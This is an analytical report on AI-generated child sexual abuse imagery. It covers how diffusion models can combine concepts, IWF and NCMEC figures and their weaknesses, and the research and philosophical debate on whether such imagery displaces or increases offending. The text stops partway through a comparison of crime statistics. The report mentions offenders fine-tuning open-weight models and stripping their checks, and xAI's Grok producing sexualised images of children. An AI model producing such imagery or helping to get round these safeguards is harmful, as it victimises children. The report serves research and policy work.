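# Synthetic child sexual abuse imagery: whether it displaces or amplifies harm, and what AI model safeguards can prevent

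## What synthetic abuse imagery is and how much of it is found

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video showing a person under 18 in sexually explicit conduct. Synthetic CSAM is CSAM made or altered with generative AI, software that produces pictures, video, sound or text on request. The first examples came to light in 2023. It now appears on ordinary websites as well as on the dark web, which normal browsers cannot reach.

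The term covers both wholly synthetic images, which depict no identifiable child, and manipulated images, which depict a real, identifiable child. Some manipulated images start as innocent photographs that software alters to look sexual, as "nudify" apps do. In others, a model generates the whole scene with a real child's face, sometimes the face of a person whose abuse images offenders have traded for years.

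A manipulated image of a real child has a victim whatever its viewer does next, because other people can recognise the child and mock or blackmail her with it. The argument about wholly synthetic images depends much more on their consequences: whether viewers become more or less likely to abuse a child or seek out pictures of real abuse, and whether police lose time searching for children who do not exist. People who propose synthetic images as a harmless substitute mean wholly synthetic ones.

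United States law makes a similar distinction. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) explained in August 2026 that prosecutors can use the child pornography statutes against an image of an identifiable child but must use federal obscenity law against a fully synthetic one, because the Supreme Court tied the ban on CSAM to the harm that real children suffer in its making. British law instead distinguishes images by how real they look. It treats a generated image that nobody can tell from a photograph as a photograph, and covers cartoon-like images under a separate offence, according to the 2025 data pages of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that searches for CSAM and has it removed. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* includes only the realistic kind in its main totals.

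The categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. A "wholly synthetic" image depicts a child who does not exist, but the model that produced it may have been trained on photographs of real abuse. Researchers have found such photographs in the training data of popular image models, and some offenders deliberately train models on them.

### How a model draws what it has never seen

A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures, usually billions of them, that its developer has gathered from the web. In diffusion, the most common method, the training program adds random noise to a picture, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by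 the user's text, until a new picture is left.

After training, a model's parameters hold mostly general information about what a given word tends to contribute to a picture, such as shapes, colours and textures. The model can apply several words at once, including words that never shared a caption. Combining separately learned concepts into a kind of image the model never saw in training is called concept fusion. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, demonstrated it using harmless concepts as proxies for the illegal ones. They trained diffusion models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in eyeglasses, but none of blond people in eyeglasses. The models still produced that combination when the training data held enough examples.

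Hair and glasses on a portrait are an easy case, and the experiment does not establish how readily a model combines harder pairs of concepts. But a general-purpose model's training data will include many innocent pictures of children and, unless the developer removed them, many pornographic pictures of adults. The model could therefore be able to generate synthetic CSAM even if the developer removed every abuse image from the training data.

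Whether anyone can stop the model from doing so depends heavily on where it runs. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. The company can check each request and picture, keep records, close accounts and report users, though it may do this badly, as xAI did when its Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of children around New Year 2026. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Once someone has a copy on their own computer, no outside party sees what it makes, and they can remove any checks that came with it.

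The owner can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a small set of examples to change what it produces. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of the original training and can produce small add-on files that users share. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts found 202 such models on a single dark web forum in December 2025, some of them trained to reproduce the likenesses of identified victims. The offenders the IWF observes still usually choose open-weight models. Some of their forums ban members who try hosted services, for fear that the provider's records will lead back to them.

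### What the British figures count

In 2025, IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, while the number of still images appears to have fallen. The two-year total of 15,036 in the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* implies about 7,000 items for 2024, nearly all of them stills, compared with 4,586 stills in 2025. Several open-weight video models were released in 2025, and the analysts believe that producers switched from stills to video, though the IWF does not record this systematically.

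The number of stills has since risen again. The IWF counted 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it gave for the whole of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). (The annual figure for 2025 is slightly higher, at 4,586, which would make the rise 38%.) The six-month count is about nine-tenths of the total for the whole of 2024. The increase is real, but starting the series in 2025 makes it look steeper than the full run of figures supports.

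The AI videos were also more extreme. In 2025, 65% of them fell into Category A, the most severe of the three classes in UK law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos that the IWF saw. The gap was narrower for still images, at 23% compared with 15%, and most AI stills (64%) fell into the least severe class. One plausible reason for the difference is that a person using a model faces none of the practical limits of filming. Another is that analysts search some places more than others, and the places where they find AI video may attract people with extreme tastes. We can't tell from the published figures how much each reason contributes.

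AI-generated images made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF acted on in 2025. Realistic AI imagery appeared in an even smaller share of reports, 491 out of the 312,030 confirmed reports given in the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*. Those 491 reports held about 16 files each on average, so a few large collections can change a year's total considerably. The IWF warns that its video count depends on where its analysts look and what the public sends in. It also counts files rather than children, and some creators produce long sets showing the same child.

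IWF analysts also cannot count files on private computers or in encrypted exchanges. NAAG cites an estimate that Grok alone produced some 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days, about five times the number of stills the IWF found in a year. The IWF's figures are good evidence that the material exists, is getting more realistic and now includes video, but they give only a minimum for how much of it there is.

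### How analysts decide that an image is synthetic

Nobody has a reliable test for whether an image is AI-generated. Euronews reported that analysts label an item as AI-generated when they see obvious mistakes in it or when the victim says it is fake. Sometimes a file still carries data about the software that made it, but anyone can remove that data. Analysts also used to look for a polished, airbrushed appearance, but in 2025 they found that this no longer worked because many generated images had become grainy and badly lit, like amateur photographs. The IWF says its experts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the child in it and know that the scene never took place.

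The errors therefore lead mostly to undercounting. If an image is convincing and no analyst recognises the child, it will probably be recorded as a photograph. Analysts have little legal reason to check further, because a realistic image is equally illegal under British law either way. The method also skews the sample, since new fakes of well-known victims are the easiest to identify and good-quality, wholly synthetic images are the hardest. The count therefore probably understates the kind of image most central to the substitution debate.

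Investigators may also make the opposite mistake and take a photograph of real abuse for a fake. This is likely to be rarer but worse, because they may stop looking for a child who needs help. Partial edits make this mistake more likely. Kale and colleagues note that when an offender uses a model to change part of a genuine abuse image, it becomes hard to tell whether the file shows ongoing abuse, a victim whom police have already found, or something invented. Some defendants now exploit this doubt by claiming that genuine recordings of their crimes are AI-generated, which the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) calls the "deepfake defence".

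### Why the American figures mislead

The American numbers are far larger and much harder to interpret. US companies must report any suspected CSAM they become aware of to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. Reports with some link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Some accounts put the figure for the first half of 2025 at 485,000, and others at a little over 440,000. When it came out, newspapers and politicians took it for a surge in synthetic images, and Kale and colleagues, writing in 2026, still describe the 440,000 as reports of AI-generated material.

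Most of the 485,000 reports did not concern AI-generated material. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, and in January 2026 it told Bloomberg that none of its reports did. They came from scans of pictures gathered from the web, which Amazon ran before training its own models on them. The scanner used hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn pointed out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies ticked the same box for a newly generated image, a typed request that produced nothing and an old photograph in a training set. Amazon's reports contained so little detail that NCMEC could not pass on anything useful to the police.

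Most of the files turned out not to be abuse images. To be cautious, Amazon had set its scanner to flag loose matches. It filed 1,098,047 reports about training data in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the year's AI-linked total. When its staff reviewed them, they confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and found the other 99.6% to be false alarms, which Amazon has retracted. NCMEC says Amazon's reporting improved markedly in early 2026.

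NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives a breakdown of the 1.5 million, with every figure rounded down.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data (nearly all since retracted) | 1,100,000 |
| CSAM in training data, other companies | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing synthetic CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it with an uploaded image and a text prompt | 30,000 |
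| Users altering an abuse file with an AI tool, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based grooming | 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, role unclear | 133,000 |

The figure of 182,000 "actionable" reports, which NAAG and others quote, is the sum of the three rows about users. It covers all of 2025, so it isn't comparable with the figure of 440,000, which covers only the first half of the year and measures something different. Nor is it a count of synthetic images, because four-fifths of the reports concern people putting an existing abuse file through an AI tool, which doesn't necessarily mean that the tool produced a new image. The rows below Amazon's add up to about 70,000 fewer than the 400,000 reports that should remain. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* says NCMEC could not establish AI's role in more than 200,000 reports,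 which would account for the difference.

Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in synthetic CSAM. That is right about Amazon's reports, but later full-year figures complicate the conclusion. Even without Amazon, AI-linked reports rose from at most 67,000 in 2024 to about 400,000. This doesn't establish how much misuse itself rose, because reports also increase when companies look harder or gain users. OpenAI sent roughly 80 times as many tips in one part of 2025 as in the same part of the previous year, and its users' behavior is unlikely to have worsened that much.

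The number of files that NCMEC's own staff have examined and labelled as AI-generated is a better guide to the material itself. Staff labelled 158,000 files this way between 2023 and 2025, while companies marked only about 11,000, so the form that inflated the number of reports also undercounted the files. Even 158,000 is small beside the 61.8 million files of every kind that companies sent in 2025 alone, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified victims, so at least those cases involve real children.

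Neither organisation's headline totals separate wholly synthetic images from manipulated ones. Childlight, a child safety research institute, has asked for a category for each, and until hotlines adopt them nobody can say what share of the material depicts no real child. Better counts would still not answer the two questions on which policy depends. The first is whether people who use the material commit fewer offences against children, more, or about as many as they would have anyway, and what other harm it does. The second is how far safeguards can prevent its production, given that some models run on a company's servers and others on the offender's own machine.

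## How imagery could lower or raise offending

According to the substitution hypothesis, access to synthetic imagery reduces contact offences (sexual offences against a child in person) or demand for images of real abuse. According to the escalation hypothesis, using such imagery makes a person more likely to seek more extreme material or contact with children. Each hypothesis includes several mechanisms, which apply to different people, and one mechanism can operate even if another does not.

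### Substitution

In the familiar version of the displacement argument, imagery is an outlet. A man with a lasting sexual interest in children has urges that build up unless he can relieve them. Pictures let him do that alone, so he spends less time in the state of mind in which he might approach a child. This lowers offending only if he would otherwise have offended and the pictures don't strengthen his sexual interest in children.

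In the other version, people who now view images of real abuse switch to wholly synthetic ones, demand for new recordings falls, and anyone who abuses children to supply that demand has less reason to do so. This doesn't require any change in viewers' own risk of committing a contact offence, but they do have to replace real images with synthetic ones rather than view both. *Artificially Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material is not a victimless crime*, an opinion piece in The Critic, reports that commenters on AI-generated pictures of children on an image-sharing site often offered to trade images of real abuse. That is good evidence that synthetic images can lead people to real ones, but little evidence of how often they replace them, since someone who had quietly switched would have no reason to post an offer. Replacement also reduces abuse only if producers respond to demand, and a man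 who films his own abuse of a child for himself and shares the recording later won't stop because fewer strangers want it.

### Escalation

Tolerance is one possible route to escalation. Familiar material arouses a user less over time, so he looks for something newer or more severe, which a generator can always supply. The evidence for this comes largely from adult pornography and is mixed. *Lawless space theory for online child sexual exploitation material offending* (Steel, Newman and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1986 study in which users drifted towards more extreme pornography, but also work that found no such change in arousal. Even if tolerance is real, an endless supply of new material might lead a person to contact offending or might keep him looking at images instead.

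Imagery might also reinforce the fantasy, because each use pairs sexual reward with the thought of a child. The psychologist Michael Seto considers a similar idea about offending in *The Motivation-Facilitation Model of Sexual Offending* (Seto, 2017), but notes that the evidence does not support learning as an explanation of paedophilia. If reinforcement happens, it more plausibly strengthens an existing interest than creates one.

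Imagery may also weaken the inhibitions that keep people from offending. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) cite research in which users of CSAM seldom endorsed abuse outright but played down its harm. Users can readily make that excuse for a picture of a child who does not exist, and may later extend it to photographs of real children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of a direct link between such beliefs and the risk of offending.

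People who look for images also meet others who want them. Criminologists use the term "differential association" for the way offenders learn motives, excuses and techniques from one another. Steel and colleagues cite a survey of abuse sites on the dark web that classed 2% of the sites as educational, a category that included manuals on grooming children. A man who runs a model alone at home may have less of this contact than one who trades photographs, which would count in favour of synthetic images. But he may go to the same forums to get fine-tuned models.

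Finally, images that seem safe may attract people who would never have looked for photographs of abuse. In a British survey that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, 40% of adults either believed that AI-generated CSAM was legal or were unsure. Some offenders seem to want to draw such people in. The IWF has recorded forum users discussing AI images as a deliberate "gateway" for outsiders. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, has found that many people who view CSAM online had no earlier preference for children and reached it through an escalating pornography habit, according to The Critic. Unlike the other mechanisms, this one increases the number of users, which greatly affects the arithmetic below.

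### What two theories of offending predict

Faupel and Przybylski concluded in *Etiology of Adult Sexual Offending*, written for the US Department of Justice, that no single cause explains sexual offending. Seto's Motivation-Facilitation Model therefore combines several. A person first needs a motivation, which may be paedophilia or another unusual sexual interest, a high sex drive, or a strong drive to find new partners. He also needs something that overcomes his self-control, which may be a lasting trait such as impulsiveness or a passing state such as drunkenness or low mood. Finally, he needs an opportunity, usually access to a child with no protective adult nearby.

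Seto regards people convicted only of image offences as a compelling test of the model. Many probably have a sexual interest in children, yet have no known contact offence. As the model predicts, they score lower than contact offenders on measures of antisocial behaviour and have less access to children. Image-only offenders with longer criminal records are more likely to offend again. In Seto's account, many have enough self-control to avoid offending against children in person but not enough to resist the images.

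Seto's model is compatible with imagery either raising or lowering risk, and he does not use it to predict which. Imagery could lower risk by calming a temporary state, such as arousal or distress. It could raise risk by weakening self-control, which is why Ó Ciardha and colleagues class synthetic CSAM as a facilitator. They also class it as a situational factor because it is so easy to get. Under the model, any change in contact offending, up or down, should be largest among people who combine a motivation to offend with poor self-control and access to children. A cautious man who never meets children already has a low risk, so imagery can't lower it by much.

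The model also implies that imagery used as an outlet could prevent only some abuse, because it would offer little to men who offend without a sexual preference for children. Seto estimates that only 50% to 60% of sex offenders against children are paedophilic, and those who abuse children in their own families are unlikely to be.

Steel and colleagues proposed Lawless Space Theory to explain where people offend online and why people who use CSAM have some puzzling habits, such as keeping to outdated software and rarely hiding their tracks. A lawless space is any technology whose users believe that nobody capable of stopping them is watching. They propose that offenders choose the space that meets their needs with the least "friction", meaning cost, effort and anxiety. Each session without trouble makes the space feel safer, and the presence of other users makes it feel normal. As users become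 more comfortable there, moving elsewhere seems like more effort. They take precautions that reduce their anxiety, unless the precautions get in the way.

Steel and colleagues did not write about image generators, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues apply the theory to them and see models that run offline as a vast new lawless space. The theory gives reason to doubt that generated imagery will replace photographs. It predicts that long-standing users of photographs will be slow to give up sources they know, even for something with less legal risk, and that newcomers will start with software they already use for innocent purposes, which now includes image generators. The theory also implies that a warning works best at a person's first attempt, before use without consequences has reduced their fear. It does not cover whether someone who settles into such a space goes on to abuse a child, and Steel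 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has followed individual offenders' use of technology over time.

### The philosophical case for an outlet

The most developed defence of substitution comes from philosophers and predates today's image generators. In *The ethics of pedophilia*, Moen (2015) started from the principle that paedophilic acts are wrong because they harm children or put them at serious risk of harm. An invented child cannot be harmed, so he reasoned that fictional stories and computer-generated pictures could be wrong only because of what they lead to, and he found no good evidence that they lead to abuse. He thought they might even reduce it, tentatively citing falls in sex crime after pornography became easier to get, including the Czech figures of Diamond and colleagues. He added that sexual preferences seem largely stable. Nobody expects gay or straight pornography to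 change a viewer's orientation, so he saw little reason to expect these pictures to make anyone more paedophilic. He concluded that using them can be permissible, absent a convincing argument to the contrary.

Moen and Sterri (2018), in *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography*, responded to two objections. The first is that enjoying simulated abuse shows disrespect for children and a bad character. They replied that a man who did not choose his attraction, and who uses a surrogate so as to leave children alone, is in one sense showing them respect. The second is that surrogates trigger actual abuse. They cited an internet survey in which 84% of respondents called child erotica a useful substitute for contact, and a six-year study of people charged with possessing CSAM, in which possession alone did not predict contact offences among those with no earlier contact offence. They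 also quoted the psychologist James Cantor, who has observed that men offend when they feel most desperate and believes that blocking harmless outlets makes them more desperate.

Moen had earlier claimed only that access to such content may reduce abuse, but he and Sterri, both philosophers, now held that there was most reason to expect it would. The evidence was no stronger. As Moen and Sterri admit, survey respondents may misjudge or misreport their own behaviour, and these respondents also had an obvious interest in the answer. The six-year study, taken at face value, points to no increase rather than a decrease. The claim of a benefit therefore rests on national crime figures and one clinician's impression. In the chapter's main text, Moen and Sterri say they know of no study showing the opposite correlation, but a footnote cites Norwegian research suggesting that the spread of broadband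 may have increased sexual violence, including child abuse.

Their policy proposal was more cautious than their prediction. They wanted some form of computer-generated material to be legal but not openly sold, and suggested that governments experiment with the rules. One option was to limit access to people who register with a psychiatrist, though they worried that many who might benefit would never come forward. *The Ethics of Sex Robots* (Sterri and Earp, 2021) defends a harm reduction approach to regulating sex robots, on the assumption that a robot, like a dishwasher, cannot be harmed. It offers regulators a principle but leaves open whether child-like products reduce harm.

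### The replies

Christensen, Moritz and Pearson (2021) say outright in *Psychological perspectives of virtual child sexual abuse material* that virtual material does not prevent future offending, and that it can act as a "progressive addiction". They say it puts no limit on what a user can see done to a child character, and suggest that someone who moves from virtual material to real children may be more desensitised than other offenders. Their paper is theoretical and draws on research on people who use images of real abuse. Their category of virtual material also includes text and drawings, as they explain in *Virtual child sexual abuse material depicts fictitious children* (Christensen, Pearson and Moritz, 2022). The mechanism is plausible, but the claim that virtual material does not prevent offending needs data on what users later did.

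Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that the technology now in use differs from what Moen and Sterri imagined, which was fictional pictures that involve no real child. Actual models may have learned from photographs of abuse, many users make images of children they know, and teenagers make images of classmates. They also reject the comparison with medical harm reduction, because a clinic gives a drug user a measured dose under supervision, whereas synthetic CSAM is available in private and in unlimited amounts, and anyone can copy it. This objection is strong against the material that now exists but weaker against a scheme that goes through a psychiatrist, although such a scheme would still need a way to stop patients from passing files on.

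They allow that a carefully controlled form of synthetic material might help some individuals live without offending. It would have to be distinct from AI-generated CSAM as it exists today, and it could not depict real children or be built from representations of them. Research would have to meet strict ethical and evidential standards and examine whether any benefit is sexual at all or comes from meeting a need for relationships. Taken literally, the condition about sources excludes essentially every general-purpose image model, because these models learned what children look like from photographs. Drawings or hand-built graphics might meet this condition.

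Moen's argument that a particular man does nothing wrong by using a wholly synthetic image needs only the premise that using it doesn't make him more dangerous or harm anyone else. Moen and Sterri's recommendation of legal access as a way to protect children requires offending to fall across the whole population, including anyone who starts using the material because it is legal. Stable preferences are not enough to ensure this, because a man's willingness to act on his orientation can change even if the orientation doesn't.

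Some contact offenders began with images, but images may still have held back a larger number of other people, so opponents who argue from escalation need more than examples of it. Prohibition can also rest on other grounds. *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* (Danaher) argued for criminalising robots designed for simulated child abuse even if nobody is harmed, so its argument doesn't depend on the data. Ó Ciardha and colleagues likewise list several harms, such as those to identifiable children, that don't depend on what a viewer does next. Their claim to rely on well-established mechanisms rather than speculation is fair for these harms, but they nearly always qualify their statements about escalation with "may".

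Much of the remaining dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Moen treats the images as permissible until someone shows that they cause harm. Ó Ciardha and colleagues call harmlessness an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. When the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images in 2002, it required a stronger causal link to abuse than the government could show.

### Adding up the two effects

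Simple bookkeeping makes the disagreement easier to see. Divide users into those who already used abuse imagery before synthetic images arrived and those who start because of them. Then:

**change in offences = (existing users × change in their risk) + (new users × change in their risk)**

"Risk" here means the share of a group who commit a contact offence in a year, counting one offence per offender for simplicity. "Change" means the difference between what these people do and what they would have done without synthetic images.

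All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 100,000 existing users, and having synthetic images as an outlet lowers their risk of offending from 1.0% to 0.9% a year, which means 100 fewer offences. Suppose the images also attract 20,000 new users, whose risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, which means 100 more offences. The two effects cancel out, so the total stays at 1,020 offences a year.

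In this example, each hypothesis is true of a different group of people, and the net effect is zero. A researcher who studied only existing users would find that imagery prevents a tenth of their offences, and one who studied only new users would find that it multiplies their offences by six. The net effect also depends heavily on the number of new users, which hardly anyone in the debate tries to estimate. With 10,000 new users, synthetic images would prevent a net 50 offences a year, and with 40,000 they would cause a net 100.

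Imagery could lower offending among some existing users and raise it among others, and their average would not show this. Seto's model gives a reason to expect such differences, since people vary so much in self-control and opportunity. The table splits the hypothetical 100,000 users into groups without changing their average.

| Group (all figures invented) | People | Risk without synthetic images | Risk with them | Change in offences |
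|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing users with good self-control | 90,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | −180 |
| Existing users with poor self-control and access to children | 10,000 | 5.5% | 6.3% | +80 |
| All existing users | 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | −100 |
| New users | 20,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% | +100 |

Someone running a treatment programme would want to know about the first two rows separately, because the same material helps one group and endangers children near the other. If some people abuse children to sell recordings but don't use the imagery themselves, the formula would need a third term for them, because a fall in demand would reduce their offences too.

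### What good evidence would look like

To estimate the net effect, a study would need to know the size of both groups and how much each group's risk changed. The changes in risk are harder to measure. If new users offend more than other men, the images may have raised their risk, or men already at higher risk may have been more likely to seek the images out. According to Seto, a causal claim requires evidence that the two things vary together and that the supposed cause comes first, and the researcher must rule out other explanations. A study would therefore need to follow people from before their first use and compare groups that differ in access to synthetic images but not in underlying risk.

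The study would also have to count offences that never reach the police. Steel and colleagues cite an estimate that victims report only 35% of sexual assaults. Researchers who relied on convictions could even get the direction of the effect wrong, because police who catch a man with images will look harder for other crimes. Confidential surveys of users and surveys of victims would help, though both have gaps. The researchers would also need to record the use of wholly synthetic images, manipulated images and photographs separately, since a finding about one may not apply to the others.

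Detecting the benefit would also require a very large study. Under the usual statistical conventions, a one-year comparison needs nearly 150,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.0% to 0.9%, which is more than all the existing users in the example. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% would take only about 2,200 in each group. So even where the two effects cancel out exactly, researchers would be far more likely to detect the concentrated harm than the thinly spread benefit, provided that they could find the new users.

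Researchers cannot run a randomised trial, which would normally solve the problem of comparison by letting chance decide who received the images. In many countries, handing out the images would be a crime. The trial would also put children outside it at risk without their consent, and the outcome it would measure is child abuse. Researchers would be ethically bound to act if they suspected abuse, and few participants would answer honestly if they knew they would be reported. Testing the effect on new users would be even worse, because it would mean introducing the material to people who had never sought it.

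Danaher (2019), in *Regulating Child Sex Robots*, considered the roboticist Ronald Arkin's suggestion that child-like robots could treat paedophiles as methadone treats heroin addicts. Danaher had generally favoured experimenting with new technologies before banning them, but here he concluded that the hypothesis probably had no reasonable prospect of a successful test. The psychiatric registration that Moen and Sterri proposed would not provide an adequate test for images either. It could show how registered patients fared, but they would be a small and unusually motivated group, and the results would not cover people outside it who were drawn to the imagery. Laboratory experiments on mood and arousal, which Seto would like to see more of, can test single steps in a pathway to offending but do not measure offences.

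Researchers have to rely on natural experiments, such as a change in law or technology that alters access for a whole country. The country's crime figures then reflect the effects on both existing and new users, but also everything else that changed at the time.

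## What crime rates show when access to pornography changes

Advocates of substitution most often cite natural experiments from countries that legalised pornography, or stopped enforcing the law against it, between the late 1960s and the 1990s. In the best-known cases, recorded sexual offences against children fell over the long run. Economists later studied a similar question using the uneven spread of broadband, which allowed better comparisons, but their findings conflict.

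### Denmark, Japan and the Czech Republic

The Danish researcher Berl Kutchinsky started this line of work. Denmark repealed its ban on pornographic writing in 1967 and decriminalised pornography generally in 1969, followed by Sweden in 1970 and West Germany in 1973. Kutchinsky compared police figures from the three countries for 1964 to 1984. According to *Real-life World Effects of Pornography* (Diamond, 1999), he found that recorded rape rose modestly in Denmark and Sweden and not at all in West Germany, while non-violent sexual offences fell in all three. In West Germany, recorded sexual offences against under-14s fell by about 10% between 1972 and 1980, and those against under-sixes by more than half, while recorded crime of all kinds rose by 50%.

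Esses (1985), in *Field Data on Availability of Pornography and Incidence of Sex Crime*, noted that reported sex crimes in Denmark were steady from 1948 to 1966 and then dropped sharply, so the drop began shortly before the first repeal of the pornography ban. Wider access could still have contributed, because publishers were already defying the ban and courts were growing more lenient, but the early drop makes it hard to say when access changed. The total also combines different kinds of offence. Court, an Australian critic, complained that the argument had moved from rape to minor offences, which are more frequent. A fall in peeping and indecent exposure can therefore lower the total even if child abuse does not fall.

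Kutchinsky objected to how others reported his results. A reviewer had written that the Danish studies found large and lasting drops in crime and that researchers then measured similar correlations worldwide. In *The Politics of Pornography Research*, Kutchinsky pointed out that he had done both the Danish studies and the worldwide research.

*Pornography, Rape, and Sex Crimes in Japan* (Diamond and Uchiyama, 1999) covers 1972 to 1995. Japan kept its obscenity law during this period, but judges and police interpreted it increasingly loosely, especially around 1990 and 1991. Japan had no specific law against child pornography, and Diamond reports that pornography using minors was easy to buy. Recorded rapes fell from 4,677 in 1972 to 1,500 in 1995. The share of victims under 13 fell from 8.3% to 4.0%, or from roughly 390 victims to 60, counting one victim per case. Diamond and Uchiyama concluded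 that a massive increase in pornography had accompanied a marked decrease in sex offences, particularly those by and against juveniles, though they acknowledged that various social factors might be involved.

Recorded sexual assaults in Japan rose instead of falling. Police recorded fewer than 3,000 a year from 1975 to 1990 but 3,644 in 1995, an increase of more than a fifth during the years when controls on pornography loosened fastest. Because the population also grew, the rate per person was almost the same at the end of the whole period as at the start. Even so, Diamond's review describes a significant decrease in every category of sex crime.

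The Czech study that Moen cited is the most relevant of the three because the change was abrupt and possessing child pornography was legal for nearly two decades afterwards. The communist government had banned even pictures of nudity. After it fell in late 1989, pornography spread quickly, and by 1995 one publisher was selling more than 4 million magazines a year. The study compared the 15 or so years before the change with the 18 years after it. Reported child sexual abuse dropped markedly at once, rose to peaks in 1995 and 1998, and then resumed its fall. Reported rape rose briefly, then returned to its earlier level of 500 to 750 cases a year. Robbery, assault and non-sexual murder all increased. The study concluded that pornography displaces sexual offending, that child pornography probably does the same, and that artificially produced material might serve in place of images of real children.

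### Why the falls are hard to interpret

Czech child abuse reports had been falling since the early 1970s, for reasons the study's authors say are unknown. Their main test compares the average before 1989 with the average after it, and any series in steady decline will pass such a test. Suppose reports start at 1,000 a year and fall by 20 every year for 34 years. The average is 840 for the first half and 500 for the second, although nothing happened in the middle. A better test would ask whether the decline sped up after 1989, and the peaks of the 1990s suggest that, for a while at least, it reversed. (The study also gives an identical test statistic for child abuse, which fell, and for rape, which it describes as stable. At least one of them is probably a slip.)

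Trends in non-sexual crime provide a rough check on whether society was becoming safer overall. Non-sexual crime rose in the Czech and West German cases, which strengthens the evidence there that pornography displaces sexual crime. The Japanese evidence is weaker because murder fell by about 40% and non-sexual assault by about 60%, compared with 68% for rape. Displacement by pornography would not explain the fall in murder, and whatever made Japan less violent in those decades probably accounts for much of the fall in rape.

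Police figures also depend on how many victims come forward and what officers record. Johnson, in *Is Rape a Crime in Japan*, estimates that only 5% to 10% of Japanese rape victims go to the police, who record half or less of what they hear. Recorded cases are therefore at most about 5% of the total. If that share fell to 2.5%, recorded rape would halve even if the number of rapes stayed the same. Diamond reasonably argues that the share rose instead, since Japan set up special police units in 1983 and later opened a rape crisis centre, both of which should have encouraged reports. But the share of recorded rapes committed by strangers rose from 62% in 1979 to nearly 80% in 1995, and Diamond says the police concentrated on strangers. He takes the shift to mean that rape by relatives and acquaintances became rarer, but it could equally mean that police recorded less of it. This matters a great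 deal for children, because their abusers are so often people they know.

These papers tend to treat falls in crime rates as real and rises as artefacts. Diamond's review attributes the Danish and Swedish increases in rape to better reporting, and the American increase of the 1970s to a change in recording. The Czech study attributes the child abuse peaks of the 1990s to a crackdown on child prostitution and to false accusations in custody disputes. Each explanation may be correct, but a sceptic could explain away the falls just as easily, and the data are not enough to tell who is right.

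National totals also don't show whether the people who used pornography were the ones who committed abuse. Abuse might fall because children were better supervised, even as men who used pornography became more dangerous. The Czech study had no ages for victims or offenders and no measure of how much child pornography was in circulation, only figures for magazine sales and internet connections. Its conclusion about child pornography is inferred from a period when nearly every kind of sexual material became available, while the country moved to democracy and capitalism and its crime rate rose sharply.

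### Broadband in Norway and Germany

A study of a single country before and after a reform has no comparison group. The spread of broadband provides one, because some towns got it years before others for reasons that had little to do with crime. Economists call such a reason an instrument, meaning something that changes internet access and affects crime only through that access. Researchers compare places by the instrument rather than by how much broadband residents chose to buy, so that they don't mistake the effects of wealth or education for those of the internet.

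In Norway, a public programme with limited funds extended broadband in stages between 2000 and 2008. *Broadband Internet* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2013) found that internet use substantially increased reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes. Victims might have become more willing to report crimes, or offenders might have found it easier to meet victims, but none of the paper's tests pointed to increased reporting as the explanation. The paper concluded that the internet also made people more likely to offend, possibly through pornography.

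West Germany laid out its telephone network in the 1960s, when the length of the copper wire to the exchange did not affect calls. Early broadband (DSL), however, worked only within about 4,200 metres of wire. The German study, *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* (Nolte, 2017), used this limit to compare small municipalities that shared an exchange, some inside the limit and some outside. Between 1996–99 and 2005–08, recorded child sexual abuse in places where more households could get DSL fell relative to places where fewer could. Rape did not change detectably. A later version by the same economist, *The internet effects on sex crime offenses* (Diegmann, 2019), again reports substitution.

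The two results for child sexual abuse can be expressed on the same scale. The Norwegian numbers come from a 2011 draft discussed on the political science blog Good Authority.

| | Norway (Bhuller and colleagues, 2011 draft) | Germany (Nolte, 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of access | Internet use | Households able to get DSL |
| Change in recorded child sexual abuse for each extra percentage point | +0.16 per 100,000 people | −0.59 per 100,000 people |
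| Average recorded rate | About 25 per 100,000 | About 10 per 100,000 |
| Change as a share of that rate | +0.6% | −6% |

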